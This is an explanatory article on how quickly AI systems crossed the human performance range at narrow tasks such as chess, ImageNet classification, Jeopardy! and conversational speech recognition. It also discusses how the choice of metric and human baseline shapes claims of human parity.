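# How fast AI systems went from weak to superhuman at specific tasks

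## What counts as weak, human-level and superhuman

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have surpassed the best people at specific tasks including chess, Go and sorting photographs into categories. Earlier systems were often worse than a human beginner at the same tasks, and the time taken to go from that level to superhuman has varied widely. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project on the history and likely course of AI. Programs that classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to above that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The time also depends on which levels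 of performance count as weak and superhuman.

### Terms

A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or a small family of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives generating images and predicting protein structures as examples of such clearly scoped work. Such a system can be better than any person at its task and useless outside it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, and excludes the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

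Researchers usually compare narrow systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A typical example is the yearly ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010. The organisers published labelled images for training, kept the test labels secret, and scored each team's predictions on their own server (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

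A benchmark score can be compared with human performance only if people have been tested too. A reference level is a stated human standard for that comparison, such as a beginner, a trained person or a champion. The human range is the span of performance between a beginner and the best human. The crossing time is the number of years between the first system at beginner level and the first system above the best human. A system is superhuman if it outperforms the best measured human on a stated task under stated conditions.

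Some writers use finer grades. The Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, compares systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th, and one in the next grade the 99th. A "superhuman" system must outperform everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only in the 99th-percentile grade. AI Impacts also doesn't treat that match as the point when AI surpassed humans at chess, because winning a match does not prove a higher rating. It uses 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating.

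The best person measured at a task may not be the best person at it. The top score tends to rise as more people take a test, so a system may be superhuman against fifty people but not against fifty thousand. Chess has a long record of rated tournament play, and its best measured player is probably close to the best there is. Hardly anyone practises ImageNet classification, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know what a highly talented and trained person would score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the same tasks and with the same instructions and tools as the system, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. It notes that beating the sample's top score would be a stronger test than reaching its 99th percentile, but that the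 uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

### Word error rate, top-5 error and Elo

The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "please call the office before nine on the second Monday", which is ten words, and the system writes "please call an office before nine on second Monday morning". The system wrote "an" for "the", dropped the other "the" and added "morning", so it made three errors in ten words, a word error rate of 30%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

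Microsoft researchers used this measure for a well-known claim of human parity, meaning a score equal to that of a particular group of people on a particular test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. The researchers measured the human rate by adding the recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of a commercial vendor, where one person transcribes and a second corrects, so it reflects ordinary paid work. Earlier studies of related recordings had found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription by several people and 9.6% for quick transcription. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but a system with a 5.8% error rate would do worse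 than the careful transcribers and much better than the quick ones.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of people. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family members, Xiong and colleagues measured error rates of 11.0% for their system and 11.3% for the transcribers, and claimed parity there too. A team at IBM then ran its own human transcription of the same material. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), the team concluded that parity on Switchboard was attainable but had not yet been achieved, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

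For ImageNet the standard measure is top-5 error. Each image carries a single label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, so a system that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers dealt with this by allowing five guesses per image and accepting the answer if any of them matched the label. The error is then a simple fraction:

top-5 error = (test images with no match among the five guesses) / (all test images)

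Russakovsky and colleagues also tested two people on the task. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 and labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the first person's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it did a little worse than the first person and made about half as many errors as the second. A year later *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first published result better than the 5.1%. The margin of 0.16 percentage points is too small to rank the two scores with any confidence, because the human figure comes from one person labelling 1,500 images and has a standard error of almost 0.6 points. The paper also said that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising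 objects in general.

Games have no answer key, and strength shows only in results against opponents. An Elo rating, named after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, the expected score of A per game is

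E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score, E, of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The formula can also be used to estimate the rating gap from results. If A wins 89 of 100 games against B and loses 11, E is 0.89 and A has scored 89/11, or about 8.09, times as much as B. The gap is then 400 × log10(8.09), or about 363 points. A hundred games give only a rough estimate. With 83 wins the estimate would have been 275 points, and with 95 wins it would have been 512.

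Draws make rating gaps harder to interpret. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and the leading chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, which is a gap of only 100 points by the formula. In shogi (Japanese chess), where draws are rarer, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight against the champion program Elmo, which gives a larger gap of about 400 points despite the losses. Elo ratings are also valid only among players who have met directly or through common opponents, so ratings of programs and people are comparable only if enough games connect the two groups.

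### Before, across and beyond the human range

The history of a task has three stages: the approach, from the first attempt to beginner level; the crossing, from beginner level to above the best human; and any progress after that. These stages can differ greatly in length. By AI Impacts' dates, the first complete chess program, from 1957, already played at about beginner level, so the approach took almost no time and the crossing took 49 years. In image classification, systems took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to surpass a trained one, so counting from the first attempt gives over 17 years for a crossing that took three. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the approach at between 0 and 19 years and the crossing at more than 30.

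Progress beyond the best human is the hardest of these to compare between tasks, because much depends on the measure. Chess ratings kept rising for at least 14 years after 2006, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. ImageNet top-5 error cannot fall below zero, and mistakes in the labels make it unreliable as it gets close. Russakovsky and colleagues judged that two of the 204 images that both annotators labelled had the wrong official label.

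### How the reference levels change the answer

An invented example shows how much the crossing time owes to the choice of levels. Suppose a test has a maximum of 100 points. The worst adult scores 20, the average adult 50, a typical professional 80 and the best person ever 95. Somebody tests the best AI system every year, with these results in selected years:

| Year | Best system's score | Human level passed that year |
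|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 | none |
| 2003 | 21 | worst adult |
| 2007 | 38 | none |
| 2010 | 51 | average adult |
| 2015 | 81 | typical professional |
| 2019 | 90 | none |
| 2023 | 96 | best ever |

The crossing time is then any of the following:

| Lower level | Until above a typical professional | Until above the best ever |
|---|---|---|
| Worst adult | 12 years | 20 years |
| Average adult | 5 years | 13 years |

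All four cells describe the same systems. A writer can make AI seem to overtake people quickly by measuring from the average adult to the typical professional, or slowly by using the opposite corner of the table, and report the data correctly either way.

ImageNet has a milder version of the same problem. To set a beginner level, AI Impacts had five people try the task with no time limit and took their median score, 81% correct. A system first beat that in 2012. If the beginner level were the lowest of the five scores, 74%, the crossing would start in 2011, when the winning entry got 74.2%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began from a question posed by AI Impacts, treated the annotator with the 5.1% error as the average human, while AI Impacts used the same annotator as the top of the human range. The project set beginner level at about twice the average human's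 error rate and superhuman level at half of it. Its dates were 2013 and 2017, a span of four years instead of AI Impacts' three.

For some tasks, there is no date for when AI reached the lower level. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers tested poker programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so it is hard to tell when a program first played as well as a beginner.

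### Calendar time and training time

Crossing times count the calendar years that a whole field needed, including the years in which nobody had a good method. A single training run with a good method takes far less time. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random play, with no knowledge beyond the rules, and trained a separate copy for each game. The chess copy passed Stockfish after four hours, and the shogi copy passed Elmo after less than two. The Go copy took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals. Each copy therefore went from below any beginner to superhuman in about eight hours or less. In chess, this came about sixty years after the first complete program.

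Those hours don't measure the computing power or earlier research involved. DeepMind generated the practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so four hours of chess took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. It used another 64 newer chips to train the networks. It also already had a method to work from, since AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, its earlier program for Go.

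Training time can shrink quickly as methods improve. The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol trained for several months, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), but AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training.

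## IBM Watson's quiz-show results from 2007 to 2011

In 2007, IBM's existing question-answering program could answer 13% of the clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In 2011 its successor, Watson, beat two of the show's most successful champions. IBM tested successive versions on the same kind of clue, whereas the histories of chess and image classification combine the work of many teams. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reported the results up to early 2010 and compared them with those of human winners.

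### The game and the decision to answer

Three contestants play on a board of 30 clues in six categories, each clue with a dollar value. One player picks a clue and the host reads it aloud. A light then shows that the buzzers are live, and the first player to press may answer. Anyone who presses before the light comes on must wait a fraction of a second to press again. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. A second board follows with double values.

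Each game has three hidden clues called Daily Doubles. Only the player who picks a Daily Double may answer it, after betting part of their winnings. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which everyone bets. Clues are statements and players reply with questions, so the correct reply to "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" is "What is Argentina?"

Because wrong answers cost money, a contestant has to judge how likely an answer is to be right before pressing the buzzer. For a clue worth V dollars and an answer with probability p of being right, the expected gain from answering is

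pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

This is positive when p is above 50%. The best threshold differs from 50% because a player who stays silent may let an opponent score. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that a contestant in a typical early position should try a $1,000 clue at a confidence of 44% or more. Once an opponent has got the clue wrong, the threshold rises to about 67%, because contestants tend to get the same clues wrong. Watson also raised its threshold when it was ahead and lowered it when it was behind, according to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by the project's leader, David Ferrucci.

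IBM therefore needed two numbers to describe performance. Precision is the share of attempted clues that a player gets right, and percent answered is the share of all clues that the player attempts. A higher threshold usually means fewer answers but better precision.

Suppose two systems can each answer 40 of 100 clues correctly, and each attempts 50. The first has perfect confidence estimates, so its attempts include all 40 clues it can answer, for a precision of 80%. The second has no useful confidence estimates, so its attempts include about 20 right answers, for a precision of about 40%. If a right answer earns $100 and a wrong one loses $100, the first system earns $3,000 and the second loses about $1,000, although both have the same accuracy over the full set.

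### How well people play

To set a human standard, Ferrucci and colleagues analysed the winners of nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered between 40% and 50% of the clues, with 85% to 95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% with 92% precision. IBM judged that a computer would need to answer roughly 70% of clues with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less, to compete with champions.

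The target for percent answered is higher than Jennings's own figure because a human winner's percentage includes only the clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer. Watson had no rivals in IBM's tests, so its percentage includes every clue on which its confidence was high enough to answer. Ferrucci and colleagues pointed out this difference, but a chart that plots both percentages on the same axes makes the human players look less knowledgeable than they were.

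Tesauro and colleagues later estimated how often people would have tried to answer by simulating games and adjusting the players' attempt rate and precision until the outcomes matched records of more than 150,000 clues. They made separate estimates for average contestants, the 100 players with the most wins and the top ten. They also calculated each group's accuracy on Daily Doubles, where nobody competes for the buzzer and the player has to answer. In the table, the share right out of all clues is the attempt rate multiplied by precision.

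| Contestants | Clues attempted | Right when attempted | Right out of all clues | Right on Daily Doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 61% | 87% | 53% | 64% |
| 100 best | 80% | 89% | 71% | 75% |
| Ten best | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% | 80.5% |

### The program IBM started with

IBM's existing program was PIQUANT, short for Practical Intelligent Question Answering Technology. Four people had worked on it for six years, mainly for the question-answering test at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations. It ranked among the top three to five systems there, with about 33% of its answers correct. TREC questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues, and teams had a week to answer 500 of them.

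The researchers spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to the quiz, then tested it on 500 randomly chosen clues without enforcing the game's time limit. It answered 13% of all the clues correctly, and 47% of the 5% on which it was most confident. OpenEphyra, an open-source program developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did about as badly, answering less than 15% correctly.

Missing information explains little of this, since PIQUANT's text collection contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues. Some of it was due to a lack of tuning, because IBM deliberately limited its work on these two programs, and Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that more effort would have improved both. But the team also spent many months adding published methods to the old design, with no significant effect on the results, so more tuning alone would probably not have improved PIQUANT much.

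### How Watson answered a clue

In the last quarter of 2007 the team adopted a new design called DeepQA. It collected many possible answers, looked for evidence for each, and chose among them only at the end. The main steps are shown below, using the Chile clue as an example.

To analyze a question, the program parses the clue and looks for the word that gives the type of answer, such as "country", and the part that the answer would replace, such as "this country". Some clues have to be split into parts. One asked for the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, so the program had to find the four before it could compare their positions. IBM could not write a separate set of rules for every type of answer, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained about 2,500 types.

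Watson finds candidate answers by searching a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, with no connection to the internet. It extracts several hundred candidates. For a few types of answer, such as countries and US presidents, it can also take candidates from a fixed list. The right answer was among the first 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Watson could not answer most of the other clues correctly, however good the later steps were. A quick filter then reduces the candidates to about 100.

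**Evidence scoring.** For each remaining candidate, the program searches again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then assess the results. Some count shared words, while others check dates, locations, grammar or the reliability of the source. In the Chile example, Bolivia gets higher simple search scores because the news often covered its border dispute with Chile. Argentina scores higher on location, supporting passages and source reliability.

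Grammar helps the program choose between candidate answers that appear in the same sentence. One clue called for the person who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and the program found a sentence about Ford pardoning Nixon. Matching words gives the two names almost the same score. A scorer that compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence gives Nixon a higher score, because he received the pardon.

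Watson combines candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and merges their scores. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers then weights each kind of evidence, ranks the candidates, and estimates the probability that the top one is right. For the Chile clue, the model ranks Argentina ahead of Bolivia. If the probability is above the threshold, Watson tries to buzz.

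No single evidence scorer accounted for much of Watson's accuracy. In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) tested the full system on 3,508 clues that neither it nor its developers had seen. Answering every clue, it got 71.1% right. With all 50 evidence scorers removed, it still got 50.0% right. Removing any one scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

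### Progress between 2007 and 2010

This structure helps explain why Watson improved gradually. The team looked for groups of errors, estimated how much a fix could gain, and tested the fix in the whole system. Welty gave several examples in *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*. When asked for the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology, an early version answered "How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman", a film title, instead of Pasteur. One of the evidence scores was far outside the range seen in training, so the team capped such scores. When asked which foreigner first addressed a joint session of Congress, in 1824, the system answered "President Bush". The team added a check on dates, which favoured the correct answer, Lafayette.

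By September 2008, DeepQA could answer more than half of all clues correctly. By the end of that year, when it answered 70% of clues, about 70% of its answers were right, which is about 49% of all clues. In 2010, when it answered the same percentage, about 85% of its answers were right, or about 60% of all clues. Average contestants are estimated to get 53% of all clues right, so Watson probably overtook them at answering clues between those dates. The comparison is rough because the contestants attempted fewer clues and made fewer mistakes on them.

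Ferrucci and colleagues described progress after some early jumps as "incremental but steady", and said it had slowed in recent months because the remaining problems were either very difficult or affected few clues. The results partly support this description. Accuracy over all clues rose from 13% to more than 50% in less than two years, and then by about 20 points in the next two. But when Watson answered 70% of clues, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 30% to 15% between the end of 2008 and 2010, which is a large improvement even if the gain in percentage points was smaller than before.

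Speed improved much more abruptly. At the end of 2008 the program needed two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The team then divided the work among 2,500 processor cores, cutting the time to between three and five seconds. Two hours divided by 2,500 is about 2.9 seconds, so the extra hardware accounts for practically the whole gain. The program could use that hardware because it could examine hundreds of candidate answers at the same time.

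Watson's development took only four years but required a large amount of work. About 20 researchers worked on it during the first three years, five times as many as had worked on PIQUANT. They ran more than 5,500 experiments, or about five a day, at an average of 2,000 processor-hours each. The total of 11 million processor-hours equals about 1,250 years on one processor.

### Practice games and the televised match

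IBM tested the complete system in a replica of the television studio, with clues from unaired episodes. In the first series, from October 2009 to March 2010, Watson won 47 of 73 games, or 64%, against former contestants of ordinary strength. According to McKinsey's *Changing the game*, an account by one of the people who beat Watson, nobody with more than two wins on the show could take part.

In autumn 2010 Watson played 55 games against finalists and semi-finalists from the show's Tournament of Champions and won 39 of them (71%). A player of equal strength would win about a third of three-player games, and the standard error on Watson's 71% is six percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. Since the earlier series, IBM had improved how Watson answered questions and added better methods for betting and choosing clues, so better answering explains only part of the change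 in results.

In less than a year, Watson had gone from beating ordinary contestants in most games to beating strong champions in most games. How long it took to cross the whole human range is unknown, because IBM did not measure beginners. Every contestant has passed a 50-question qualifying test, so even an average one is well above an ordinary viewer. Beginner level may have been close to 13%, or Watson may have passed it unnoticed in 2008.

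The final match was against Jennings and Brad Rutter, who had won more prize money on the show than anyone else. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that they played on January 14, 2011, at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. The match was broadcast a month later. The two-game totals come from Tesauro and colleagues, and the scores for the separate games come from the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011) and The Christian Science Monitor's *Watson on Jeopardy*.

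| Contestant | Game one | Game two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

The second game was closer than its final score suggests. Jennings led by $15,000 to $6,273 at one point, according to HPCwire (2011). eWeek reported that he was still ahead late in the second round, but Watson then found both Daily Doubles and finished the round $5,240 ahead. All three contestants got Final Jeopardy right, and Watson's large bet accounts for most of the rest of its final lead.

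Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" in Final Jeopardy of the first game, where the category was "U.S. Cities". Its confidence was 14%, against 11% for the right answer, Chicago, and it would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue. According to Gianchandani, the team had tried strict rules about categories and found that they did harm. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month when the category required one, the researchers limited such answers to the twelve calendar months. Watson then missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar.

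### Was Watson superhuman?

Watson's win over Jennings and Rutter, arguably the two best players in the show's history, is weak evidence that it was the better player, because it was only one match. Watson would have had a one-in-three chance of winning even if all three contestants had been equally good. Ferrucci and colleagues warned beforehand that so few games would not give a statistically meaningful measure of its ability to answer questions, particularly because Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy can decide the score. The 55 games against champions are much better evidence, although those opponents were generally weaker than Jennings and Rutter.

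IBM's own figures make doubtful Ferrucci's later claim that the computer had been better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions. Watson got 71.1% of unseen clues right when it answered all of them. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the 100 best players would get about the same share of all clues right while skipping a fifth of them, and that the ten best would get 78% right while skipping about a seventh. A test on separate clues may slightly understate Watson's accuracy in a real game, where it learned from the answers to earlier clues in a category. The human estimates may also be too high, because they assume that all people are equally fast on the buzzer. If the champions were faster, the simulation would have counted some of their speed as knowledge.

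Daily Doubles avoid the buzzer problem because only one contestant can answer. The ten best players got 80.5% of them right. IBM estimated Watson's chance of getting one right at about 75% at most, and only when it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. So the best human players probably still knew more answers than Watson, or at least found more of them when they had to reply.

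Watson won so often largely because it was fast on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that it would win 80% of contested buzzes against two average contestants, 73% against two champions and 70% against two players of the highest class. With equal speed it would win a third. A full game has 57 ordinary clues, so if all three players tried to answer every one, Watson would get the first chance at about 40 of them at the 70% rate, instead of 19.

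IBM tried to make the contest fair. In *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!*, Gondek (2010) explained that Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the board and then had to press an ordinary buzzer with a mechanical thumb. Watson could react only to the electronic signal that opened the buzzers, whereas the best human players anticipate the end of the host's sentence and can press sooner than Watson's fastest reaction. HPCwire reported that Jennings and Rutter sometimes beat Watson to the buzzer when it had the right answer ready.

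But anticipating the signal consistently is hard, and a player who presses too early loses time. The New Yorker (2011) quoted a surgeon who said a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press the button. After the match, Jennings said that he could not buzz "with perfect timing" whenever he knew an answer, according to TheWrap's *What ‘Jeopardy’ Champ Ken Jennings Learned From Watson*. The estimated 70% share of contested buzzes already includes any advantage people gain from anticipation, so Gondek's argument does not remove the objection.

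*Quizbowl* (2019) makes the same criticism, arguing that reflexes are almost as important as knowledge in *Jeopardy!* Quizbowl, a competition popular with students, lets players interrupt a question as soon as they can answer. Its questions start with obscure hints and become easier, so the player who knows more can usually answer earlier. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) also recommends questions of this kind for comparing systems with people. A win in that format would have been better evidence of knowledge because it would have depended less on reaction time.

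Betting gave Watson another advantage. Before each Daily Double, it estimated its chance of being right and calculated how each possible bet would change its chance of winning the game. Human players tended to bet too little. On the last Daily Double of a game, they bet $2,870 on average, while the best bet by IBM's calculations was $6,220. Betting the wrong amount lowered their chance of winning by between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points per bet, compared with about 0.25 points for Watson. This is probably the project's clearest case of superhuman performance, although IBM judged the bets by its own simulation of the game. In further simulations, better decisions about betting, clue selection and buzzing raised Watson's win rate from 50% to 70% with no change in its ability to answer.

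IBM and the show's producers also agreed to exclude clues with pictures, sound or video, and clues that needed special spoken instructions from the host. Gondek noted that the show made the same allowance for contestants who could not see or hear. Word puzzles, which make up only 2% to 3% of clues, stayed in. By 2011 Watson was probably better than nearly all human champions at winning a text-only version of *Jeopardy!* with these buzzer rules, but it was not better than the best people at answering the questions.

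### Results on TREC questions

In 2008, IBM and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University also tested how well DeepQA could answer questions other than *Jeopardy!* clues, using the TREC questions on which PIQUANT had originally competed. Without adaptation, DeepQA got about 35% of them right, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues, even though the TREC questions had a simpler form.

The researchers then added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised TREC answer types and found candidates of those types. They also retrained the final ranking on TREC questions so that the system could learn which evidence mattered for them. Adding the older components took only a few weeks, and the adapted system got more than 60% right. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both scored below 50% on the same kind of question, although their developers had designed them for TREC.

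When IBM repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and 67% afterwards. The score before adaptation was higher than in the first experiment, which suggests that two more years of work on the quiz had improved the system's general ability to answer factual questions. The 16-point gain from adaptation shows that it still needed training for the new task, as it did when IBM began preparing it for medical questions. Ferrucci and colleagues gave no human score on the TREC questions, so the experiment does not show whether the adapted system reached human level.

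## Repeated tests of speech recognition and speech assistants

Watson received its clues as text, so it didn't have to transcribe the host's speech. Researchers have tested speech transcription on the same kind of telephone call since the 1990s. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri have to transcribe a request and then answer it. They are scored in a separate series of tests, which is shorter and less rigorous.

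### Switchboard error rates from 1995 to 2021

Speakers in the Switchboard calls hesitate, restart sentences and run words together, which makes the calls much harder to transcribe than speech read aloud. According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognition technology in summer 1996 had a word error rate above 45% on Switchboard and below 5% on read speech. The Switchboard rate was an improvement on earlier results, which a 1995 abstract quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) put at around 70%.

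The table also gives results for CallHome, the calls between friends and family members.

| Date | Team | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | – |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | – |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | – |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% | – |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
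| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The first three figures are second-hand, as quoted in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), which reported 8.0% for its own system. The 6.6% comes from *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016), and the 6.2% from *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016).

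All the results from 2015 on are for the same recordings, which the US standards institute NIST used in a 2000 evaluation. The Switchboard part has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words. The 15.2% comes from a 2004 evaluation, which presumably used that year's own recordings, and those were harder. One of IBM's 2017 networks had an error rate of 7.2% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test and 10.1% on the 2004 test. The improvement was therefore smaller than the fall from 15.2% to 8.0% suggests.

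But progress was uneven. Between 1995 and 2004 the error rate fell by about 11% a year. It then stayed near 15% for a while. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) calls this period a plateau. The error rate fell by about 18% a year from May 2015 to August 2017, then by only about 4% a year until 2021.

### What neural networks changed

A traditional recogniser cuts the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds and looks for the words w that make this product as large as possible:

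P(w) × P(a | w)

Here a is the recorded sound. P(w), from a language model, is the probability that somebody would say the words w. P(a | w), from an acoustic model, is the probability of that sound given those words. Suppose a mumbled word in "we got married ... June" sounds slightly more like "and" than "in", with acoustic probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the language model gives "in" a probability of 0.02 and "and" only 0.001, the products are 0.008 for "in" and 0.0006 for "and", so the recogniser correctly writes "in".

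Older acoustic models described each variant of a speech sound with its own set of bell curves, so each variant needed enough training examples. Saon and colleagues recalled seeing no benefit from using more than about 10,000 variants with these models. A neural network shares most of what it learns between variants, which let them use 32,000. Deep networks produced the first large gains on Switchboard in 2011, and by 2015 several teams could reach word error rates of 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than before.

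The next gains came from networks that use more of the sound before and after each slice. In Microsoft's 2016 tests, a plain deep network had an error rate of 10.2%, while a ResNet, a network type first developed for recognising images, had 8.6%.

Language models improved in a similar way. The older kind estimated the next word from the previous three. A recurrent neural network can use all the previous words of the utterance and learn which words are used in similar ways. Adding such networks lowered the ResNet system's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Combining it with several other acoustic models lowered the rate to 5.8%, the figure on which the parity claim was based. The amount of training data also mattered, since the same ResNet had an error rate of 7.7% when Xiong and colleagues trained it on 300 hours of calls instead of 2,000.

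The final gains toward human level came from many small improvements rather than a single invention. In 2017, Microsoft lowered its error rate from 5.8% to 5.1% by making small improvements to every part of its system. For example, letting the language model use the whole conversation up to that point reduced one version's error rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%. IBM had a similar experience with Watson, in which no single evidence scorer mattered much.

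The speed surprised people in the field. In April 2016, Saon and colleagues expected further gains to be considerably harder and to probably require a breakthrough and much more training data. Six months later, Microsoft had cut the error rate from 6.6% to 5.8% using well-known types of network and about the same 2,000 hours of speech.

### The dispute over the human error rate

For years researchers had quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. Xiong and colleagues could trace this number only to a "personal communication" cited in an older paper. They measured the rate themselves and got 5.9%. IBM's system, with an error rate of 6.6%, was 2.6 points worse than humans by the old figure and 0.7 points worse by the new one.

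IBM doubted the 5.9% and asked Appen, a transcription company, to repeat the measurement. Three transcribers worked independently, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* reports these error rates:

| Transcriber | Switchboard, unchecked | Switchboard, checked | CallHome, unchecked | CallHome, checked |
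|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM took the second transcriber's checked results, 5.1% and 6.8%, as human performance. Its own system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. The human figure for Switchboard, 5.1%, surprised IBM, which had expected something closer to 4%.

Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that Appen knew about the experiment, picked transcribers with good records, and had them listen to the recordings many times. IBM also chose the best of the three after scoring them on the test, which makes the human result look slightly better. Appen's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's had worked on separate fragments. Stolcke and Droppo argued that more transcribers,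 or transcribers allowed to confer, would do better, so there is no obvious point at which to call the result human performance.

That is a fair objection to treating 5.1% as a limit, but the CallHome claim still fails, because Microsoft's system had matched only ordinary commercial work there. Appen's worst unchecked transcript had an error rate of 8.7%, well below both the 11.3% of Microsoft's transcribers and the 11.0% of its system, so choosing the best of three people cannot explain the gap. Much of it came from missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times in the CallHome recordings, whereas Appen's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues themselves suggested that pressure to work quickly might explain the omissions.

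In the more careful journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues described the human figure as an error rate for "commercial bulk transcription" and said that recognisers were approximating human parity, given enough of the right training data.

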